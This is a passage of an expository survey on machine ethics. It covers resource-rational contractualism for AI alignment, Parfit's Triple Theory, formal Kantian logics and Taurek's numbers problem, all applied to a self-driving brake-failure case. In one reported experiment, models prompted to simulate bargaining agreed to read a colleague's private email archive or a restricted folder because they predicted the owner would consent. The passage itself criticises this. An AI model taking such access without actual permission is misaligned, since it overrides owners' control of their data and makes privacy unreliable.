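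However, the model favors people with more bargaining power. If one party will go hungry without a deal and the other will hardly notice, the hungry one gets less. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people dividing resources together reached arrangements close to what the Nash product predicts and considered them fair. They also concede that some people have almost no bargaining power, and that many of us think such people have basic rights anyway.

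### Cheaper ways to reach the same answer

Negotiating every decision would take far too long. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a theory called resource-rational contractualism, in which human moral thinking consists largely of shortcuts that take reasonable time and effort and approximate the results of bargaining. Weighing people's welfare and following rules are both such shortcuts. Levine and colleagues call the result a "triple theory" of moral cognition, after Parfit's theory of the same name.

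Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI. Their shortcuts vary in how the bargain is reached and what it is about. People can actually bargain, a machine can simulate the bargain, or it can reuse the result of an earlier bargain. The bargain can be about a single case, how much weight to give each person's welfare, or a rule.

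| | A single case | Weights for people's welfare | A rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bargaining | A citizens' assembly debates one decision | Health bodies negotiate how to share out limited funds | A legislature negotiates a law |
| Simulated bargaining | Virtual bargaining | Implied valuation | Universalisation |
| Stored results | Precedent | Established weights | Established rules |

Virtual bargaining means imagining what everyone affected would say about a case and what they would agree to. Implied valuation means asking what a person would infer from an action about how much weight the actor gives their welfare, as when someone concludes from a friend's lateness that the friend doesn't care much about their time. In universalisation, the machine compares an imagined world in which everyone acts as if a rule existed with one in which nobody does, to decide whether to adopt the rule.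 Real bargaining over a single case comes closest to the ideal and takes the most resources, while following established rules takes the fewest and is the least accurate.

Viewing rules as stored results of bargaining also explains why a rule can lapse. Levine, Franklin and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours are at a New Year's Eve party and want it to go on, the people the rule protects have agreed to an exception. A machine that knew this, and understood the ban as a rough substitute for such agreements, would let the party continue, but a police officer who knew only about the noise would reasonably stop it.

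### Trading accuracy against cost

The published version of the paper contains a formula for choosing among the methods. If method m leads to arrangement xₘ at cost C(m, xₘ), the machine should choose the method that maximises

E[ Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where E stands for the expected value, since the machine is unsure what other people want. The cost includes computing time, the memory needed to store a rule and the trouble of asking people questions.

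Suppose a machine is deciding whether to break a rule that protects someone's property. It assigns probability p to the case where breaking the rule would benefit both people involved, with gains of 2 and 3 and therefore a Nash product of 6. Otherwise no deal is possible and the machine should leave things as they are, for a product of 0. Following the rule always leaves things as they are and takes effort equivalent to 0.1. Simulating a negotiation reveals whether a deal exists and takes effort equivalent to 1. The simulation is worth 6p − 1 and the rule −0.1, so the machine should simulate only if p is above 0.15. This resembles Agrawal and Danks's account of when to reconsider a maxim, except that the machine seeks mutual benefit instead of the greatest total good.

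Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and its results depend on arbitrary choices of units. The Nash product avoids comparing people's utilities because changing one person's scale does not affect which arrangement ranks first, but the scale does matter once we subtract a cost. If we measure the second person's gain in units half as large, it becomes 6 instead of 3, the product doubles to 12, and the threshold for p falls to 0.075. A machine with p at 0.1 would then simulate a negotiation instead of following the rule, although only the units have changed. The number of people also affects the result arbitrarily. Adding a third person who gains 0.5 halves the product, so the formula implies that the machine should put less effort into finding a deal because the deal would benefit more people. A developer could avoid both problems by expressing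 a deal's quality as a fraction of the best available Nash product and deciding how much computation each percentage point is worth, but that decision would need its own justification.

### An experiment with four language models

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested whether instructions could get language models to make this trade-off. They developed their prompts on 130 short stories adapted from research on human judgment. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had used similar stories to study virtual bargaining in people. In the stories, a wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who is away and cannot be reached. In the hard cases the damage is slight, such as replacing one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one, and the reward is over $1 million. In the easy cases the damage is serious and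 the reward is under $20, as when Hank is offered ten cents to pour concrete down the drains.

The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half hard and half easy, which the team produced with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a figure for a $1 million grant application. The figure is in a restricted folder belonging to a collaborator, Dr Chen, who can't be reached, but a permissions mistake lets the assistant read it. In the easy counterpart, opening a file of confidential genetic data would save the assistant's director about 15 minutes but might trigger an audit and end Dr Chen's research.

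The researchers labelled the answers themselves by asking which choice would be mutually beneficial. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and follow it in every easy one. They gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) four kinds of prompt, and measured effort by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in each response.

| Prompt | Instructions | Easy cases | Hard cases | Effort |
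|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate | Very low |
| Rule-based | Find the obvious rules and apply them | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Low |
| Virtual bargaining | Simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Highest |
| Resource-rational | Choose one of the last two methods, then apply it | Nearly perfect | More accurate than rules, with more use of bargaining | Between rules and bargaining |

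The resource-rational prompt told models to apply a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The prompt seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the benefit may differ for the much stronger models released since.

These results are good evidence that a short prompt can change how a model reasons and how much effort it uses, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning is morally sound. The bargaining prompt instructed models to look for mutual benefit and ignore prior ideas about rights. Mutual benefit was also the standard for the labels, so a model that followed the instructions was almost bound to score well. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral conflicts and cases that better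 represent what AI agents encounter.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Hank's neighbour benefits from the plastic flower only if Hank shares the money, but in the story he can spend it however he likes. The neighbour would no doubt agree to the exchange for a share of the $1 million, but that doesn't make it acceptable for Hank to damage the flowerbed and keep all the money. Similarly, the grant would fund the research group of the assistant's director, and the story mentions no benefit to Dr Chen.

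In another hard case, an AI assistant can save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away on an urgent family trip. DeepSeek R1 refused under the minimal and rule-based prompts. Under the other two it agreed, reasoning that Chloe would consent because her bonus and her job depended on the project. The bargaining prompt told it to assume that its decision would not set a precedent, which is false for software that many offices use. If assistants routinely open private archives whenever they predict that the owner would consent, some predictions will be wrong, and nobody can rely on an archive being private. Universalisation is designed to detect such effects, but the experiment did not test it.

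### What would the six people agree to?

To apply the Nash product to the brake-failure case, we have to specify what would happen without an agreement. Suppose first that everyone would certainly die, and measure each person's gain by their chance of survival. If the vehicle stays on course, the product is 0.7⁵ × 1, or about 0.168. If it swerves, the product is 1⁵ × 0.1 = 0.1. The parties should therefore agree to let the vehicle stay on course, as they would under maximin.

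The two rules give different answers when there are more people on the road:

| People on the road | Maximin | Nash product | Fewest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay | Stay (0.343 against 0.1) | Tie |
| 5 | Stay | Stay (0.168 against 0.1) | Swerve |
| 7 | Stay | Swerve (0.082 against 0.1) | Swerve |

If the risks are independent, the product in this calculation is also the probability that everyone survives. In Switch, someone is certain to die whichever track the trolley takes, so the product is zero for both options and cannot be used to choose between them.

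In reality, the six people would not all be certain to die if they failed to agree; that baseline just simplifies the arithmetic. If the vehicle would stay on course without an agreement, swerving would raise each of the five's chance of survival by 0.3 and lower the pedestrian's by 0.9, so he would refuse. If the vehicle would swerve without an agreement, the five would refuse to let it stay on course, because each of them would lose 0.3. In both cases someone refuses to change the default, so bargaining makes no difference.

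They could agree if they bargained before knowing their places, since a rule of swerving would then give each of them the lower risk. Gogoll and Müller make the same argument, and the person who already expects to be on the pavement can object to it in the same way.

A developer who wants the bargain to produce a verdict therefore needs another way to choose the baseline. Hübner and White's distinction could provide one. If people on the pavement have a right to be left out of emergencies on the road, then the baseline is staying on course, and nobody may put the pedestrian at risk without his consent. But the verdict then follows from that right before any bargaining begins. The pedestrian might also propose a baseline with no self-driving cars, arguing that he never agreed to share the street with them.

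### The 2026 debate

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted the psychological article and published 27 commentaries on it in June 2026. One argues that consequentialism could also unify our moral shortcuts, by treating rules and rough calculations as approximations of the best overall outcome, which would take too much computation to find. The alignment paper had already acknowledged that its method could serve a utilitarian target. The efficiency of shortcuts is therefore no reason to prefer contractualism, and the case for it has to rest on the appeal of mutual benefit.

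Commentators also raise the problem that animals and future generations cannot negotiate. A program could include a dog in the Nash product by estimating what the dog would gain, but the dog has nothing to offer or withhold, so a selfish party has no reason to let it into the bargain. Future people are even harder to include, because some will exist only if the present parties make one agreement instead of another, and it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean for them.

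The theory may be hard to falsify, because any judgment that differs from an ideal bargainer's could be explained as a shortcut that failed. It is easier to test when it predicts which shortcut people will use. For example, it implies that people should think harder when more is at stake. Commentators point to studies of life-and-death dilemmas in which people often stick to simple rules, perhaps because this makes them look trustworthy. These findings are a problem for the theory as an account of human psychology, but they matter less to an engineer, who can instruct a machine to think harder when lives are at risk.

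Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They say the criticisms clarify the theory's limitations, and they use them to revise it.

Gabriel and Franklin both worked on the alignment paper, but in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* they suggest a modified version of the theory for AI, centred on impartial deliberation. This could prevent a machine from favouring whoever can most easily walk away from a deal. But it would bring back some of the difficulty that self-interest was supposed to avoid, because the pedestrian and the five could all deliberate impartially and still disagree about whether a 0.9 risk to one person is worse than a 0.3 risk to each of five.

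## Parfit's Triple Theory: combining Kant, Scanlon and rule consequentialism

Derek Parfit thought that careful, impartial people should not have to disagree so deeply. In *On What Matters* (first two volumes, 2011), he argued that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He claimed that once each camp repairs the faults in its own theory, all three theories support the same principles. If he was right, a developer would not have to choose between Scanlon's complaints and the rule consequentialist's totals, because a vehicle built on either would handle the brake failure the same way.

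### The theory and its purpose

On the Triple Theory, as Chappell sets it out, an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that meets three conditions:

- the principle is optimific, so its universal acceptance would make things go best;
- it is uniquely universally willable, so it is one of the only principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept;
- nobody could reasonably reject it.

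Parfit wanted the three theories to agree mainly to defend his belief that there are moral truths, rather than to give practical guidance. He thought that deep disagreement between thoughtful people was one of the best grounds for doubting that such truths exist. Chappell doubts that agreement would help much, because any number of coherent rival moralities would remain possible whether or not anybody held them, and act consequentialists and virtue ethicists seem to fall outside the agreement anyway.

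### What Parfit changes in Kant

Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a maxim unless one could rationally will it to be a universal law. A maxim is the policy a person acts on, sometimes together with the aim behind it. In the Tanner Lectures *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) credits the formula with handling overfishing and pollution. Each act does imperceptible harm to each person, so people who consider only the effects of their own acts may see nothing wrong, but no one could rationally will that everyone acts this way.

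The appeal to maxims causes other problems. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever is best for himself. He could not rationally will that everyone be an egoist, since other people's egoism would hurt him. On Kant's formula, everything he does is therefore wrong, including saving a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The maxim "Never lie" raises the same problem. Kant could not rationally will that nobody ever lies, even to keep a murderer from finding a victim, so his own formula implies that he acted wrongly whenever he followed this maxim and told someone the truth. Parfit proposes ignoring the policy and considering what the person is intentionally doing, including the relevant effects that the person foresees. This suits machines because a developer can list what a vehicle does and predicts without deciding whether it has motives.

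Applying Parfit's revised formula requires a description of the act, and Chappell points out that the formula presupposes some independent way of telling which features are morally relevant. A man might be happy for everyone to feel free to kick people called Bob, for example, but the victim's name is not morally relevant. Chappell adds that this dependence may sometimes leave it unclear which acts count as the same kind.

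Parfit also changes who does the willing. "What if everyone did that?" is a weak test for people who will never be on the receiving end. A white hotel owner in the age of segregation could rationally will that every owner exclude black guests, because every owner around him already did. The rich could will that nobody give anything to the poor, since the poor have nothing to give them. Chappell adds the case of a man who can save his own life only by committing murder. He might will that everyone think such murders permissible, because even living in that world is probably better for him than dying now.

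Parfit therefore asks what everyone could rationally will, including the excluded guests and the murder victim. He holds that people ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. In the brake-failure case, the principle that all vehicles swerve must be one that the pedestrian could rationally will, as well as the motorist who never walks anywhere.

### What Parfit changes in Scanlon

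Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for reasons that are personal and individual. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Parfit explains why he would relax both restrictions.

Suppose a principle tells doctors to give one patient twenty more years of life instead of giving five more years to each of a thousand others. If we compare people one at a time, the single patient has the strongest complaint, since he stands to lose four times as much as anyone else. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject the principle, because together they would lose 5,000 years of life. The example is good support for letting numbers matter somehow, but weaker support for simply adding up the years. Adding them up would also favour giving five patients five years each over giving one patient twenty, and some people who side with the thousand will hesitate to side with the five.

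Parfit's other example is a choice between two energy policies, one of which would greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries. The choice also affects who will be born. The people who live under the worse policy would never have existed under the better one, so none of them can say that the worse policy made things worse for them. Parfit would let people reject a principle in such special cases because it would make things go much worse. In all other cases, Scanlon could keep his rule that objections must appeal to burdens on people.

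Both changes bring Scanlon's test closer to rule consequentialism before Parfit argues that the theories converge, and critics can ask whether he made the changes for that purpose.

### From Kant to rule consequentialism

Suikkanen's *Introduction* to a 2009 collection of essays on a draft of Parfit's book sets out the central argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
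2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. There is an optimific set of principles, whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
4. "Best" means what everyone has most reason to want from an impartial point of view, so everyone has strong impartial reasons to will the optimific principles.
5. No one's personal reasons for willing something else decisively outweigh these impartial reasons. (This is the crucial premise.)
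6. Everyone could therefore rationally will the optimific principles.
7. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will.
8. People therefore ought to follow the optimific principles.

Suppose that a rule of swerving is optimific. The pedestrian, with his 0.9 risk of death, has an obvious personal reason to will a different rule. Parfit only has to show that the pedestrian could rationally put the other five first, not that he must. Chappell quotes an example of Parfit's that makes this plausible, in which a man who knows the facts and is thinking clearly chooses a painful death to save several strangers. His choice is worse for himself, but it would be odd to call him irrational.

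This idea of rational willing is broader than the one in Parfit's 2002 lectures, where he told anyone applying Kant's formula to set aside altruistic reasons. Under that restriction, the pedestrian could hardly will a rule that directs vehicles at him.

It is harder to believe that a parent could rationally will a principle that sacrifices their child. Parfit replies that a universal law applies to everyone at all times, so the choice may affect millions of lives, enough to outweigh any reasonable partiality. Chappell finds it strange that the permissibility of sacrificing your child to save five people should depend on how many unrelated people will live later. Parfit falls back on asking what people would choose if they did not know who they were. But if partiality towards one's family is rational, it is unclear what justifies making people choose as if they had no family.

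The claim that everyone could will only the optimific principles depends on what reasons each person has. If swerving is optimific, the five people on the road have both personal and impartial reasons to oppose a rule of staying on course and no reasons to favor it, so they could not rationally will it. The pedestrian's personal and impartial reasons conflict, so he could rationally will either rule. Chappell notes that a more permissive view of rationality makes it easier for the pedestrian to will the optimific rule, but harder to show that nobody could will a different one.

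Someone who could will a rule may still lack sufficient reason to follow it. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that we do not always have sufficient reason to act as rule consequentialism requires. For example, a burdensome rule might save thousands of people if everyone accepted it, even though one person's compliance on one afternoon would save nobody. This matters because, as Suikkanen explains, Parfit wanted to show that morality never requires us to do something we lack sufficient reason to do.

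### Ties, future people and the meaning of "best"

Jacob Ross, whose essay Suikkanen summarises, attacks the argument at two points. Several sets of principles might be equally good from the impartial point of view. Personal reasons would then break the tie differently for different people, so no single set would be the one that everyone had most reason to choose.

Ross also denies that the optimific principles are the only ones everyone could will. Some principles might be worse only because they allow a loss of biodiversity that harms no one, so no one would have a personal reason to oppose them. The optimific principles might also demand large sacrifices now for the sake of the distant future. If we adopted less demanding principles, we and those close to us would be better off, and the people born later would be different people who would not otherwise have existed. Everyone who ever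 lived would then have sufficient reason to will the less demanding principles.

Parfit's energy case has the same structure, and his revision of Scanlon provides part of an answer. If people may object that things would go much worse, they can reasonably reject the less demanding principles. But everyone could still rationally will those principles, so the principles would pass the Kantian test and fail Scanlon's, which is the kind of divergence that Parfit denied.

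Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, argues that the parties may have decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming people. Suikkanen summarizes the objection as a dilemma about the meaning of "best". If "best" means only what everyone has most impartial reason to want, an opponent of consequentialism can say that we all have most reason to want nobody killed as a means. The "optimific" code could then ban such killing absolutely, which would make it consequentialist in name only. If "best" has a more definite meaning, such as the most well-being, following the code might mean sacrificing individuals for the many, and people could have decisive reasons not to will it.

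Chappell suggests that Parfit could answer with what he called the Deontic Beliefs Restriction, which, like Scanlon's theory, rules out appeals to beliefs about which acts are wrong. Parfit compares two principles about destroying one person's leg to save another person's life. One forbids imposing such an injury as a means of helping others. The other allows us to impose a burden if nothing else would save someone from a much greater one. Most people like the first principle, but if its defenders can't appeal to the belief that the act is wrong, they have little to weigh against the fact that death is much worse than losing a leg.

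Otsuka replies that moral intuitions can draw our attention to a reason that is not a belief about wrongness, such as the way the act causes the harm. Chappell finds it incredible that a mere causal pattern, apart from making an act wrong, could matter more than people's lives, though he admits that this is more assertion than argument. In the brake-failure case, the pedestrian could cite his 0.9 risk and his need to rely on pavements under the restriction, but not the claim that it is wrong to steer at bystanders.

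Simon Kirchin has a different worry about "best", that some values are incommensurable and so there may be no single ranking of outcomes. Parfit replies that he had already allowed for this, calling it imprecision. Two things can be imprecisely equal, so that neither is worse than the other, and they can remain so after one of them improves slightly. It follows, he notes, that A can be better than C even though B is not worse than A and C is not worse than B. A program that keeps one candidate and replaces it only when it finds a better one would end with A or B, depending on the order in which it read the list. To find every principle that has no better alternative, it has to compare each pair.

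### How much of Kant and Scanlon survives

Susan Wolf objects that Parfit gives up Kant's respect for autonomy, which often makes it wrong to do something to people without their actual consent, even if they could rationally have consented. Parfit replies that he keeps this idea, and suggests adding a Rights Principle that gives everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

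That probably protects the healthy man in Transplant. It helps less with the brake failure, where neither the pedestrian nor the five have consented to the option that would harm them. The answer depends on which treatments the principle covers, and the phrase "certain ways" doesn't specify them. Wolf also thinks that Parfit's argument commits him to rejecting principles that protect autonomy. Parfit answers this charge at more length in *On What Matters*.

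Kirchin asks whether we should be content to jettison so much of three familiar theories for the sake of unified guidance. Parfit replies that sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew. Many Kantians have reluctantly concluded that the Formula of Universal Law cannot work, but Parfit thinks two revisions rescue it. He also says that he is defending beliefs most people hold, such as that it matters how many people a burden falls on, and that Scanlon is the one who has thrown them overboard. Kirchin also objects that a particular Kantian perspective is missing, and Parfit answers that he never meant to include every Kantian view.

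Scanlon could fairly defend the restriction to individual reasons, since it ensures that principles must be justifiable to each person separately. Bares Partal (2023), in *Una revisión de la Teoría Triple de Parfit*, points out that Parfit thought the two theories compatible despite Scanlon's criticisms in the second volume of *On What Matters*.

Parfit thinks that anyone who could not rationally will a principle has a strong ground for rejecting it. The reverse does not obviously hold, because a person can have sufficient reason both to accept something and to refuse it, as Scanlon has since observed about giving up secure possession of one's organs. The pedestrian may be in this position. He could rationally will a rule of swerving, which is all the Kantian test requires of him, but he might still reasonably reject it.

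Parfit was more cautious about the theory than its critics sometimes suggest. He told Kirchin that he had claimed only that we have strong reasons to accept it. If its implications conflicted too often with our intuitions, we could justifiably reject it.

### Worlds where moral beliefs change nothing

Parfit wanted a supreme principle of morality, which would have to hold in every possible world. Nebel (2012), in *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*, describes a world where he thinks the optimific condition fails. In Indifference World, people have moral beliefs, but these never affect how anyone acts. Some people behave well because they fear retribution or find that kindness benefits them. Everyone could accept different principles and nothing else would change, so universal acceptance of any principle would have equally good results. If this means that no principle is optimific,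 the people there have no duties, and torture is permissible. If it means that all principles are optimific, people ought to follow every one, including those that contradict each other.

Hooker could reply that accepting a rule includes being disposed to follow it. Nebel argues that Parfit cannot give this reply, since Parfit's argument from Kant assumes that people accept a principle permitting an act if they believe the act is permitted. Parfit also holds that people can believe they have a duty without feeling any motivation to do it, as may happen in deep depression.

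Parfit replied to Nebel in correspondence that if we want principles for all possible worlds, we should ask which principles would have the best effects if people accepted them in all possible worlds. Indifference World, he said, would then not affect the ranking. Nebel objects that other strange worlds would distort the result, such as one where people try to do whatever they believe is wrong, and that we should not have to consider such a world to find out what to do in ours. Parfit also suggested that accepting a principle could mean deciding to try to follow it. Nebel doubts that this fits with Parfit's earlier rejection of maxims.

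Another problem arises if accepting a principle must involve some motivation to follow it. In Mistakes World, people who try to follow a principle always violate it by accident. Things there would go best if everyone accepted a principle requiring torture for fun, because trying to torture would keep them from doing it. The theory would then make torture obligatory.

A developer can ignore most possible worlds, but something like Mistakes World could happen in practice. If an engineer has wired a vehicle's steering backwards, an instruction to steer at people will cause the fewest deaths, but nobody would conclude that vehicles ought to hit people. Nebel thinks a better theory would judge principles by what happens when everyone follows them. Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit* quotes a similar definition of "optimific", based on everyone's acting on certain maxims. For a fleet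 with identical, working software, accepting a principle and following it are nearly the same.

Suikkanen also reports Gideon Rosen's more basic objection that what makes an act wrong is surely something like the pain it causes, not a fact about which principles everyone could will. According to Chappell, Parfit replies that his formula describes a higher-level feature that covers all the more specific ones, and that the specific ones often matter more.

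### Three tests on a short list

There seems to be no published program for the Triple Theory as a whole. The sketch below is an illustration and simplifies Parfit's view. It takes a finite list of principles and gives each principle P a value V(P), which represents how well things would go if everyone accepted it, and a value uᵢ(P) for how well person i would do. A principle has to pass three tests:

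1. Optimific: no principle Q on the list has a higher V.
2. Uniquely willable: nobody can point to a Q that has a higher V and is also better for them, and no principle with a conflicting verdict meets this condition.
3. Not rejectable: no Q on the list faces a weaker objection.

The program marks an act as wrong if a principle that passes all three forbids it.

Suppose there are 100 brake failures a year and, as before, a known policy of swerving causes 30 extra deaths through its side effects. The list contains three principles: "fewest deaths" requires each vehicle to minimise expected deaths in the crash, "never steer" forbids steering at someone off the road, and "lowest top risk" requires keeping the greatest risk to any individual as low as possible. Swerving causes 90 + 30 = 120 deaths a year, and staying on course causes 150.

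| | Fewest deaths | Never steer | Lowest top risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Swerve | Stay | Stay |
| Deaths a year | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Optimific? | Yes | No | No |
| Uniquely willable? | Yes | No | No |
| Not rejectable, comparing the strongest single complaints? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not rejectable, adding complaints together? | Yes | No | No |

The five people on the road rule out both principles that favour staying on course, because "fewest deaths" is better for them and better overall. The result of the last test depends on whether we compare complaints one by one or add them together. If we compare single complaints, as Scanlon did in 1998, the pedestrian's 0.9 outweighs the 0.3 of each person on the road, so "fewest deaths" fails. No principle then passes all three tests, and the program returns nothing. If we add complaints together, as Parfit's thousand patients suggest, the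 complaints against staying on course total 1.5 per emergency, and those against swerving total 1.2 (0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.3 for the side effects). "Fewest deaths" then passes all three tests.

When the three tests agree, a developer could delete the code for willing and rejecting, keep the comparison of totals, and get the same verdict every time. The other two tests might still help explain a verdict to the public or catch mistakes, but they would never change what the vehicle does.

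With 20 emergencies a year, the tests all select staying on course, however we measure complaints. Swerving leads to 18 + 30 = 48 deaths and staying leads to 30. "Never steer" and "lowest top risk" both pass, which isn't a problem because they give the same instruction. At 50 emergencies, both policies lead to 75 deaths, which raises Ross's problem about ties. Everyone could will either policy, so neither is uniquely willable, and the program returns nothing.

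The willing test also has Parfit's crucial premise built into it. An optimific principle always passes the first half, because no alternative has a higher V. Suppose people could instead refuse any principle that exposes them to a risk of death above 0.5 when another principle would spare them. With 100 emergencies, the pedestrian would then refuse "fewest deaths", and the people on the road would still refuse the other two. The list would be empty again, even if we added complaints together.

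The implications of an empty list depend on how the theory is worded. If an act is wrong only when a successful principle forbids it, then both swerving and staying are permissible. But Parfit also used a formula on which an act is wrong unless it is permitted by some principle that everyone could rationally will. A program that applied this formula to an empty list would forbid both options. Nebel found the same mismatch in Indifference World, where one of Parfit's formulas permits everything and the other forbids everything.

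Rule consequentialism alone would have required the vehicle to swerve in the case of 100 emergencies, while Scanlon's original test would have required it to stay on course. Requiring both gives the vehicle no guidance, which supports Bares Partal's argument that merging the theories may leave open practical questions that each theory answered on its own. The developer would have to add a fallback, such as staying on course, and that fallback would decide every case where the theories disagree.

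### Programs for Kant's universal law

Programmers have made more progress with Kant's own formula. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalizes it in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. A maxim has three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. It is effective when the goal comes about if and only if the person wills the maxim. Under the central rule, acting on a maxim is wrong if it would stop being effective once everyone willed it. For example, someone short of cash might plan to borrow money and falsely promise to repay it. If everyone did this, lenders would stop lending and the plan would fail.

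Singh added about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. Singh also found that the formula leads to contradictions unless it excludes maxims that repeat themselves, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

Given suitable definitions, the program proves that lying is wrong but joking is permissible, because a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it. It also permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Singh bases this case on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument that such a murderer is hiding his intentions, so the lie is told to a liar. However, Singh writes in notes on the proof that the assumptions taken from that argument were too weak to produce a prohibition and that the proof does not use them. The program permits the lie because nothing in its assumptions rules it out, which is not Korsgaard's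 reason.

Singh devised eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. Singh's version passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the underlying logic passes none. Since Singh also used the tests to guide the programming, this result mainly shows that the program does what Singh intended.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents another system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose and tests it in three steps:

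1. Suppose that the agent wills a world where everyone with this purpose acts in this way.
2. Suppose that the agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. Look for a contradiction, and if there is one, mark the maxim as impermissible.

Olson works through three proofs by hand. The false promise fails because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones, so the agent wills both that the promise will bring in money and that it won't. Murdering a rival for a job fails because somebody else would murder the killer for the same job. Never helping anyone, in order to have more leisure, fails because people need help to stay alive and must be alive to will anything. In the logic, this last contradiction produces a duty to help some people sometimes, whereas the other two produce strict prohibitions. Olson counts this distinction and a fuller treatment of cause and effect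 as advances on Singh's version.

The proofs depend on background facts that Olson supplies. Under one of them, people believe promises to repay only if nobody anywhere makes false ones. Taken literally, this means a single dishonest borrower would destroy all trust in such promises, so there would be no need to imagine everyone making false ones. Olson acknowledges that practices like promising survive occasional breaches and that the logic needs ways to express "most" and "few".

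Both systems also rely on a person to write the maxim. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for easy money only when one's name is John Doe would pass the test, because hardly anyone could act on it. In Olson's example, a murderer who describes the act as destroying a collection of cells may get permission. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment, so the logic reduces how much moral intuition people have to program in but may not remove the need for it.

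Neither system formalises the Kantian part of the Triple Theory. Both test one agent's maxim for a contradiction, while Parfit discards maxims and asks whether everyone has sufficient reason to will a principle. Olson thinks attention to purposes is an advantage, because it can distinguish cutting pollution out of duty from cutting it for publicity. Parfit would say that the purpose affects the act's moral worth but does not make it wrong. Seiriol Morgan, another contributor to Suikkanen's collection, reads Kant in a way that is closer to the programs' approach. Morgan argues that rational willing, for Kant, means avoiding contradictions in one's will, and that Kantian ethics, properly understood, does not lead to consequentialism.

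Singh introduces the project with a self-driving car that must either run over three pedestrians or hit a tree and kill its passenger, but the worked examples are about lying. Both systems would probably fail to resolve the brake failure case. "Swerve to reduce expected deaths" and "stay on course to avoid endangering people on the pavement" would both still achieve their purpose if every vehicle followed them, so a vehicle that used this test would find both permissible. To choose between them by Parfit's method, it would need to determine whether the pedestrian has sufficient reason to accept a 0.9 risk for the sake of the other five, and neither logic can represent the strength of a reason.

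## Whether numbers count, and whether people may object to risks or only to outcomes

The sketch of the Triple Theory could give different results depending on whether it added complaints together, as consequentialists do, or compared them one at a time, as contractualists who follow Scanlon do. The disagreement is clearest when everybody stands to lose the same thing.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek saw no reason to save the five just because there are more of them, and would toss a coin. Sanders explains the toss as acknowledging that each person has the same amount to lose, which would be just as true with ten billion people on one side. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, collects passages in which philosophers read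 Taurek as requiring the toss. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs Taurek's arguments, which support a weaker claim, that we are permitted to save David.

Taurek argues from what David himself may do. If the drug were his, David could take it and let the five die. Taurek thinks that whatever David may do here, we may do too, so we cannot have a duty to save the five. Parfit replies that David's permission is agent-relative, so it allows him to favour himself but does not allow everyone else to favour him. Someone may perhaps save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. Without Parfit's distinction, it would follow that we may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if saving the life required no sacrifice from us. Taurek accepted that conclusion, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would.

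Taurek also claimed not to understand how to add up different people's pains, since nobody feels the total. Parfit answers that nobody feels fifty headaches at once within a single life either, yet a person can sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty. This is a good reply to the claim that the sum is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the sum should decide what we do. Someone who accepts fifty headaches to avoid a migraine gains from this, but fifty people who each accept a headache to spare a stranger a migraine gain nothing. Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring this "separateness of persons".

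Parfit also thinks that equal concern for each person is a reason not to toss a coin. If each person's survival matters equally, he argues, each additional person adds a claim of equal value, and a coin toss ignores those claims. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, rejects the choice between always saving more people and always tossing a coin, and holds that numbers matter but don't always settle whom to save. A lottery with one ticket per person would be one way to act on that view. A machine could easily run such a lottery, but more people would die on average than if it always saved the larger group. If five people are in danger on one track and one on the other, always saving the five results in one death. A fair coin results in three deaths on average, and the six-ticket lottery in about 1.67.

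### Breaking the tie

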